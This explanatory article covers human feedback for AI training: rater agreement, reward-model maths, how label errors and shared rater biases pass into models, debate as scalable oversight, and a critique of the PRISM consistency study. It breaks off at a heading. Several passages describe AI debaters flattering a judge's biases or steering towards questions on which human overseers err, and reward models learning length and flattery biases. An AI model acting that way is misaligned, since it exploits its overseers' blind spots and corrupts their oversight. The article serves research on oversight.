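# Human feedback as a skill: making people's judgement usable by machines, and training the people who judge

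## What human feedback is, and what would make it a skill

In AI training, human feedback is a person's recorded judgement of something an AI system has produced. The person may say which of two answers is better, what score an answer deserves, or what is wrong with it. Developers use these judgements to test a system and to change it. The best-known way to change one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The people who supply the judgements are called raters. Most are paid, and their choices shape how a model answers everyone else.

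A good rater may simply be someone who knows the subject, in which case a developer who wants good feedback on chemistry should hire chemists. Or judging outputs well, and putting the judgement into a form a machine can learn from, may be a separate skill that varies between people and can be taught. The answer affects whom developers should hire and whether training those people is worth the money.

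### From a choice on a screen to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert, who has commissioned rater data at the AI company Hugging Face, asks two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and has a joke about a three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and developers use preferences for this sort of case.

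A rater who sees the two poems side by side and picks the first has made a preference comparison. Many interfaces also let her record how strong her preference is, on a scale that runs from the first being much better to the second being much better. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only a binary signal of which answer was chosen and which was rejected. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the alternative on the screen, so a comparison yields a usable record even when both answers are wrong.

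The record goes to a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an output. Engineers typically build one from a language model, altered so that it produces a single number for each answer instead of more text. To get from numbers to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. With equal scores, the formula gives 50%. With a difference of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score does not change the result, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores (Lambert's chapter on reward modelling).

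Training then adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model scores the couplets one point above the looser poem. If the rater picks the couplets, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If she picks the other poem, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is about 2.7 times as large. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, even if the rater made it by mistake.

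In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them by whatever standard it learned from the raters' comparisons, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers.

The formula has no term for the person who judged. If 73% of raters prefer the couplets, the score difference is 1 whether the other 27% had different taste, were careless or misread the request. According to Lambert, one such number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface she used. Anyone who wants to know how good the raters are has to measure that separately.

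### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

The easiest measurement is agreement, which is how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same judgement. It requires no answer key, but it has to be corrected for chance, since two people choosing between two answers by coin toss will agree half the time.

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If both raters instead pick the left-hand answer nine times in ten, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

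Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the rater or the occasion. For scores on a scale, researchers often estimate it with an intraclass correlation. A value near 1 means that it hardly matters which rater scores an answer.

Neither number measures accuracy, which is how often a judgement matches an answer established independently of the rater. Two raters who both favour longer answers will agree with each other while making the same mistakes. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is wrong, since raters who differ about the goldfish poems may each be reporting their own taste correctly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, acknowledges that distinguishing real differences of view from error is still a practical challenge.

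Accuracy only makes sense where something could show whether a judgement is right. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, explicitly assumes that the outputs have a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it at once. For example, a person may be unable to tell from reading computer code whether it will run, but could find out by running it.

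The main concern in this agenda is systematic error, meaning errors that many judgements share. Random errors cancel out when many judgements are combined. If 101 raters each get a comparison right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

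"Calibration" is also used often in this field, in two unrelated senses. Rater calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard. Lambert uses the word in roughly this sense when he describes a six-week contract with a data vendor in which the first weeks go to "further calibration", as the buyer and the vendor's raters settle what counts as good. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a rater is and how often that rater is right. A group of raters could be well calibrated in the first sense and badly calibrated in the second if they all applied the same wrong standard with complete confidence.

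Developers could use raters' confidence to weight their judgements. UK AISI asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. There is some evidence that people are more accurate when they are more confident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged disputed claims and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of the judgements were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of 85 or more. However, keeping only the more confident judgements meant discarding nearly three quarters of the data.

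### What a rater has to be able to do

Giving feedback takes three abilities, and a person might be good at one and poor at another. A rater has to see the difference in quality between two outputs, judge it by the same standard from one day to the next, and express the judgement in a form a machine can learn from, such as a click, a score or a written critique.

These abilities do seem to be separate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. The sample was small, but the answers had not changed. *JudgmentBench* (2026) separates the third ability from the first. Its raters recovered a known order of quality far better by comparing outputs (rank correlation 0.91) than by scoring them against a rubric, a written list of criteria (0.15), although a preference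 for longer outputs may explain much of their success at comparing. If the raters could see the difference when comparing, their trouble with the rubric lay at least partly in recording what they saw.

### Irving and Askell's question

The case for studying raters as carefully as algorithms goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper starts from a plan to ask people a great many questions about what they want, train a model of their answers, and optimise an AI system against that model. If people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thinking than anyone can do in the time available. Machine-learning research cannot remove these problems, because they are facts about people. The problems grow as systems improve, since a capable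 system may give plausible answers whose errors are hard to spot.

Their main example is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In their illustration, one system recommends a holiday in Bali and the other Alaska. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this exchange, even if she hadn't thought of passports herself. They hope that the most convincing argument will be the true one, because an honest opponent can always expose a false one.

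Whether debate works depends on the judge. If she drops a bias once somebody points it out, she will reward the debater who does so, but if she enjoys hearing it confirmed, she will reward the debater who flatters it, and training will produce better flatterers. Irving and Askell conclude that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. They conjecture that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below, though they call this "only intuition". They add that the region in between could be very wide, and that the threshold could differ from question to question, so that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

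Irving and Askell had also seen judging go wrong. In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question before a layperson, with one of them lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. For a second debate, on a different question, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. Irving and Askell say these debates are not real data. Still, the fix changed the procedure rather than the judge's abilities, and the same approach may help when other raters do badly.

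Seven years later the threshold remains a conjecture. The study by Carro and colleagues comes fairly close to testing it. They had one AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue both sides of claims about ten little-known technologies for non-specialists, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. The share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

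Accuracy before the debate mostly reflects what a judge already believed, and the study did not measure skill at judging. If that accuracy did measure ability, the results would be hard to reconcile with a simple threshold, since the people began far below Gemma and became more accurate after the debate, while Gemma became less accurate. Each person also judged only one debate, so we can't distinguish good judges from lucky ones. And 57.6% is not very far above the 50% expected from guessing.

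A rival approach is to build methods that tolerate bad judgement. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a debate in which the sceptical side may overwrite the human's answers on a small fraction of questions, so the other side wins only if its argument survives that many mistakes. Irving notes that skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are wrong unusually often, and an error rate measured on ordinary questions would then offer little protection. Such a design lowers the standard that raters must reach, but it still requires knowing how often they are wrong.

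### Four tests of a skill

Irving and Askell ask seven questions about judges. Three concern procedure: which questions people answer well, whether rules for the debaters would make judging easier, and whether teams do better than individuals. Another is how well untrained people judge. The other three are whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether the ability carries over from one domain to another, and whether training improves it. These three questions, together with their remark that "judge ability is not the same as knowledge", give four things to look for before calling feedback a skill.

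The first is stable differences between people, which one round of testing can't establish. If 100 equally good raters, each right 70% of the time, judge 20 comparisons with known answers, the top scorer will very probably get 18 or more right and the bottom scorer 10 or fewer, by luck alone. The ranking has to hold up on a fresh set of comparisons. Irving and Askell's model is forecasting, where Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept it up for years.

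The second test of a skill is whether people improve with practice or teaching. Forecasting passes this test because brief training in probability still improved people's predictions one or two years later. For raters, improvement must be measured by accuracy wherever an answer key exists, because a course that only raises agreement may have taught everyone to copy the instructor, including the instructor's mistakes.

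The ability also has to transfer to new tasks, because raters who improve on the examples they practised may have learned only those examples. Irving and Askell put particular weight on this test because the judgements that ultimately matter most have no answer key, so confidence in them has to come from raters' performance on other tasks. The evidence they cite suggests that subject expertise often fails to transfer. In 2019 they hoped, but had not shown, that the ability to weigh an argument transfers better.

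Last, the ability has to be partly independent of subject knowledge. It can't be fully independent, because nobody can spot a wrong drug dose without knowing something about doses. But if some people consistently judge outputs better than others who know equally much, knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. Experts who judge badly would also be evidence of this, and Irving and Askell note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Subject knowledge may help less with judging AI outputs than with judging human work. A chemist's training prepares her mainly for the mistakes that other chemists make, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that current systems solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways.

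## How rater errors pass into the trained model

Whether raters are worth training depends partly on how their mistakes affect the reward model. Some mistakes mostly average out once a developer has bought enough comparisons, but the reward model learns others, and more comparisons only reinforce them.

### Random flips

Suppose a rater would pick answer A over answer B with probability p if she were paying attention, but with probability e she clicks the wrong button, whatever is on the screen. A becomes the recorded choice if she prefers A and clicks correctly, or if she prefers B and slips. The probability of a recorded A is therefore

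p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability into a score difference through ln(p / (1 − p)), so her true preferences imply a difference of 2.20 and her recorded ones a difference of 1.05. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than half the true difference.

Flipping labels at random with probability e multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. When e is 20%, for example, a distance of 40 percentage points falls to 24. The factor is positive as long as e is below 50%, so flips shrink a preference without reversing it. At 50% the factor is zero, and the model can't learn the preference from the labels.

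Rater errors shrink the distance between the measured preference rate and 50%, so a developer has to pay for more comparisons to tell a slight preference from a coin toss. The number needed grows with the inverse square of that distance. If raters click the wrong answer with probability e = 0.2, she needs about 1/0.36, or 2.8, times as many comparisons as she would if they made no errors. With e = 0.4, she needs 25 times as many.

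A developer who knows e can also correct for the errors, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also divides by 1 − 2e, so it fails when e is 50%. But e is hard to know. The guide puts it between 5% and 20% for most real data, while *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives 20% to 40%.

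Suppose raters never misclick but tend to prefer long answers. When the better answer is the shorter one, they pick it only 40% of the time. The implied score difference is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the worse answer gets the higher score. If such pairs make up a fifth of the data and the raters are right 90% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 80%. A rater who knows every answer but misclicks a fifth of the time is also 80% accurate. Misclicks mean the developer needs more comparisons, but the preference for length trains the reward model to score longer answers higher. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the biases that pass easily into a model, and thinks developers can detect and reduce the first two more easily than flattery.

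### Combining several raters

A developer can ask several raters to judge each comparison and take the majority answer. With three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Independent errors also shrink more than shared ones when a developer buys only one judgement per pair, because the reward model then averages over similar pairs from different raters.

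Real panels fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent votes in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI judges, language models doing a rater's job, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation averaged 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, here about 2.6 votes.

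People seem to share fewer errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human raters is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The estimate is rough because it comes from drawing labels at random from a pool of 100 per question, which hides any tendency of particular raters to err on the same questions.

Accurate judges don't necessarily make independent errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading AI judges from different companies that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

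### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote counts a good rater and a poor one equally. If raters err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever of two answers is correct, the best weight for a vote is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of 2.20, and two raters who are right 70% of the time get 0.85 each, so the good rater should overrule the pair. To use these weights, the developer needs to know each rater's accuracy, but usually has no answer key to measure it against.

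Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a version of this problem for patient records. The procedure starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of true answer, so it can distinguish a rater who often misses faults from one who often reports faults that aren't there.

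This can look circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain information about accuracy. In the simplest case, each rater chooses between two answers and is equally likely to err in either direction. Write c for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a perfect rater. For two independent raters,

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other 58% of the time. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. So c₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, which means c₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for the other two. The one extra assumption is that the raters are right more than half the time, because three raters who were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates.

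Now suppose raters 2 and 3 share a bias. Each is still right 70% of the time and still agrees with rater 1 on 66% of comparisons, but they agree with each other on 90%. The calculation gives rater 1 an accuracy of 68% and the biased pair 95%. These false figures reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the votes. The weights then favour the pair over rater 1, the best rater on the panel.

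Something like this happened with Kohli's AI judges. In 70.7% of cases, the Dawid-Skene method recovered the answer that most of 100 people had given. A plain majority vote of the judges did slightly better, at 72.0%, but independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges vote, even if every judge beats chance.

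Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate several imperfect tests for a disease with no definitive test. In simulations, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, 2023) got biased accuracy estimates whenever they assumed the tests' errors were independent but the tests shared errors. Models that allow for shared errors do better, but they work best when the analyst already knows which tests err together. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, 2026) warn that the usual statistical checks do not reliably identify those tests.

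Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For raters, these are gold items, tasks with an agreed answer that comes from someone other than the raters being checked. Gold items can expose a common bias only if whoever set the answers doesn't share it.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

With two raters a developer has a single agreement rate, and she must assume that they are equally accurate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

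agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate raters make independent errors and agree on 73% of comparisons, a typical figure for AI answers, then each rater's accuracy is a = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 84%. Each is therefore wrong on about 16% of comparisons. This is lower than the 27% disagreement rate because one of the two raters is right in every disagreement.

The 84% estimate assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Even without that assumption, one rater must be wrong in each of the 27 disagreements per 100 comparisons. That is an average of 13.5 errors each, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%. But both could be wrong on all 73 comparisons where they agree, so their average accuracy could in principle be as low as 13.5%.

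All of this assumes that there is a right answer. If 84% of raters like the couplets better in the example of the two goldfish poems and 16% prefer the joke, two raters picked at random will agree 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. That is the same rate as before, but nobody has made a mistake. The formula would still label everyone "84% accurate". The Dawid-Skene method would assign high error rates to people whose taste is consistently unusual and give their ratings less weight. A majority vote would drop their preference altogether, and a correction for random flips would exaggerate how popular the couplets are. The developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether raters are making mistakes or have different tastes, so she has to decide from the question itself whether it has a right answer.

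### Experiments with corrupted labels

The derivations describe a reward model that fits its data perfectly. To see how real reward models behave, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two reward models on the resulting datasets, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

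One measure was the reward margin, the average score difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for close calls and earlier for clear preferences (about 19% when p is 0.9), so DeBERTa fits it reasonably well, while Gemma's margin halved at a higher error rate than predicted. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more wrong labels, but the comparison can't establish this because it covers only two models, which also differ in design.

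The other measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where its accuracy was no better than chance. A developer who tracked only accuracy would notice little until corruption was very high. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much, and random flips mostly leave that order unchanged. Even so, at 10% corruption the higher-scoring answer changed in 11% of the test pairs. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some moving towards the test label and others away from it.

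Some labels were already wrong before Wu swapped any. Researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters only about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. The agreement formula gives about 24%, if researchers and raters were equally accurate and erred independently. If 24% is right, then with Wu's swaps included, roughly 33% of all labels were wrong when DeBERTa's margin halved, and roughly 41% when Gemma's did.

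Several other experiments have found reward models robust to random noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four datasets and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% instead of reversing, as expected from the derivation. They conclude that performance hardly suffers until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. That is somewhat generous, because at 30% flips the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. For a model whose best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, not far above chance.

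*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gentle decline on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all of them. Because random labels are right half the time, replacing half the labels made about 25% of them wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend kept its shape, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noise may average out only with more comparisons.

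Gao and colleagues measured the effect of label errors one step later, in the language model that developers release. They tuned a model on labels with a known share of errors and counted how often its answers beat those of the untuned version. At error rates below 30%, another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still improved the model at a 45% error rate but made it worse at 50%.

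These results are largely consistent with Wu's. They mostly measure which answer ranks higher, and accuracy drops little in Wu's results too. The disagreement is about whether the lost margin between answers matters.

Careless raters can produce a model with a systematic error that none of them has. In Wu's reward models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were corrupted. (Wu also cites 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, and the ordinary one was 0.15.) Randomly flipped labels don't favour long answers, but they weaken what the model can learn about quality, so other cues, such as length, count for more.

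The other reason comes from best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted reward model to select answers, and scored the selections with the uncorrupted model. Selection by the uncorrupted model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption rose, and at 50% selection was about as good as picking at random. Yet every reward model's own scores rose with N, even those of the model trained on pure noise, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two even when the scores are meaningless. The uncorrupted model also scored its own selections, so the test could not reveal errors it had learned from the original raters. The test did not include full reinforcement learning.

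Wu's most worrying result came from swapping the labels on the closest calls, the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models. DeBERTa's ranking reversed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins and 20% when Wu swapped 30% at random. Wu connects this to an experiment in the same paper in which people rarely noticed that someone had swapped their choice.

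Gao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Wu's. Two of their three kinds of noise fell mostly on close calls, and at equal rates they did about as much harm as the third, which flipped labels regardless of how close the call was. But their simulated raters at worst chose at random on close calls, whereas Wu reversed every close call. This difference may partly explain the conflict, because reliably picking the wrong answer teaches the model the wrong rule, while guessing adds noise. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wu also reversed every clear case in a separate condition, and that did much less damage.

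Whether the labels on close calls were right in the first place also matters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences, as estimated by reward models, harmed training, and that flipping those labels improved the result. The paper treats many of those labels as mistakes by the original raters. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so this finding and Wu's can both be true if more of Wu's close calls had correct labels.

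### What a learner needs from a rater

A reward model can learn from people who are often wrong, as long as they are right more than half the time on each kind of comparison, including short answers against long ones and blunt answers against flattering ones. A high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. It also helps if raters who can't see a difference report a tie or choose at random instead of following a habit such as picking the longer answer.

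The learner also needs raters whose mistakes differ, but a training course could make their mistakes more alike. Take the three independent raters who were each right 70% of the time, with a majority that was right 78% of the time. Suppose a course raises each of them to 75% but leaves all three with the instructor's blind spots, so that they now make identical mistakes. The majority is then right only 75% of the time, even though every rater has improved. A developer who measured only agreement, or who tested each rater separately on gold items, would conclude that the course had worked. To detect the loss, she would have to score the panel's combined answers on gold items before and after the course.

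## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Developers can measure rater agreement without an answer key, but they often don't report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

### Agreement between raters

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on comparisons of summaries, and the researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of the comparisons. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper extended the method to general instructions and reported about the same figure among its hired labellers, who ranked several answers to one prompt and could mark two as equal. The 63% mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, also from 2022, and is the rate at which the company's researchers agreed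 with crowdworkers who picked the better of two chatbot replies.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent figure, from experts who had far more time. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work in 44 occupations. People from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts justified their choices in writing. They agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time.

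So experts with an hour to judge agreed about as often as contractors had in 2022. Expertise and time may still help, because an agreement rate depends on the pairs of answers as well as on the raters. Suppose raters choose independently, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Two of them will agree 50% of the time when the answers have equal scores, 61% when the scores differ by one point, 79% when they differ by two and 91% when they differ by three. A developer could therefore raise agreement considerably by discarding close pairs, even if no rater improved. GDPval probably had many close pairs, since experts rated the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

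The interpretation of the 71% also depends on how ties were counted, because GDPval's graders could call two pieces of work equally good. If the figure covers only wins and losses, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.42, which is moderate agreement. If it also covers ties, and all three outcomes are equally common, chance agreement is 33% and kappa is 0.57, which is fairly good agreement.

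Some of the agreement may also have come from graders recognising a model and already sharing an opinion of it, rather than from the quality of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they warn that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

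### Why raters diverge

A low agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) took 100 random examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets and sorted them by cause. Raters disagreed about the length and layout of answers. They also disagreed when answers suited readers with a particular background or goal, or when requests came down to personal taste. Refusals were another common cause, with raters disagreeing about whether the model should have refused and about which of two refusals was better.

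Few of these disagreements seem to come from raters missing something on the screen. Two raters can both notice that one answer is twice as long as the other and still prefer different lengths. So although raters as a group tend to favour long answers, individuals differ in the length they prefer.

Raters may also understand the question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of the word "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Their disagreement could disappear if the developer wrote a clearer question, even though it looks like a clash of values.

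Some researchers look for disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. They asked each person for six conversations, including two about something controversial in that person's community, and gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. Participants wrote their own prompts, so there are few chances to compare two people's scores for the same reply, though some people scored the same reply more than once.

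### Does a rater repeat her own judgement?

Self-agreement matters because developers can use it to estimate how much of the disagreement between raters is due to chance. There is little data on it. In the ten-person study described earlier, people who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice 68% of the time.

That 68% has at least two possible explanations. Every rater may have a mild preference on every pair and pick her favourite 80% of the time, in which case she repeats herself with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Or she may have a firm view on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Half of the random choices will match, so she repeats herself on 36% + 32% of the pairs, which is also 68%. The developer learns something from every judgement in the first case, but from only 36% of them in the second.

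Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because all three choices match 52% of the time in both cases. With a fourth judgement, all four choices match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. To detect that small a difference, a developer would need many raters willing to make the same judgement four times.

Ghafouri and colleagues think the second sort of explanation is often right. They argue that much of what developers collect isn't preference, and they distinguish four kinds of response.

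- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion, who gives one because the task asks for it. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions often correlated only weakly over time.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever catches her attention, so a change of wording can change it.
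- A *measurement artifact* comes from a slip or a misunderstanding, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeats the user's message.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, although she may not have fully made up her mind.

They would drop the non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the instrument or screen raters when there are artifacts, and train on the rest. They propose consistency tests to tell the four apart. A developer can show the same item again later, ask for the same thing in different words, reverse the order of two answers, or check whether a rater takes the same position on different items that concern the same value. The paper tries the first two on existing data.

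### Testing the claim on PRISM

To test raters' consistency over time, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, where people had scored replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. They looked for pairs of near-identical prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

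That figure is too high as a measure of how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the person had scored two replies that differed in some way and may have had good reason to score them differently.

A robustness check in the same paper is even harder to interpret. At the same similarity threshold, it includes 43,933 pairs rather than 683 and classifies 55% of them as inconsistent. The inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely related or identical. If this rate measured self-contradiction, it should fall as the two items become more alike.

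The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the model was also the same, which left 44. They read each pair and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most striking example, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

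All three scores for the greeting are hard to defend, but a rater who does have preferences could give them for several reasons. PRISM participants first saw up to four replies from different models together, and a plain greeting may look poor beside a charming one and fine beside a broken one. A rater who scores replies relative to the others shown will give unstable scores even if she always ranks the replies in the same order, and reward models usually learn from the order.

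A few of the 44 pairs may not be retests, because both replies may have been on the screen together. After the first turn, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model to the same message, and a model can easily produce the same words twice when somebody says "thank you". The whole task, including the survey, took 70 minutes on average, so any retests were much closer together than when voters are asked the same question months apart.

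The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a response a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges went into this category. The researchers treat this as support for their classification, but it follows fairly directly from how they sorted the responses. One of the supposed non-attitudes concerned an accurate answer about geocaching that received scores of 89 and 15. People can have a stable preference for accurate answers, so a slip or a misreading seems at least as likely an explanation.

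Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify some cases differently. They also note that they examined only inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. But the cases do show that a person sometimes gives the same text very different scores, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single rating.

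### Rewording the question

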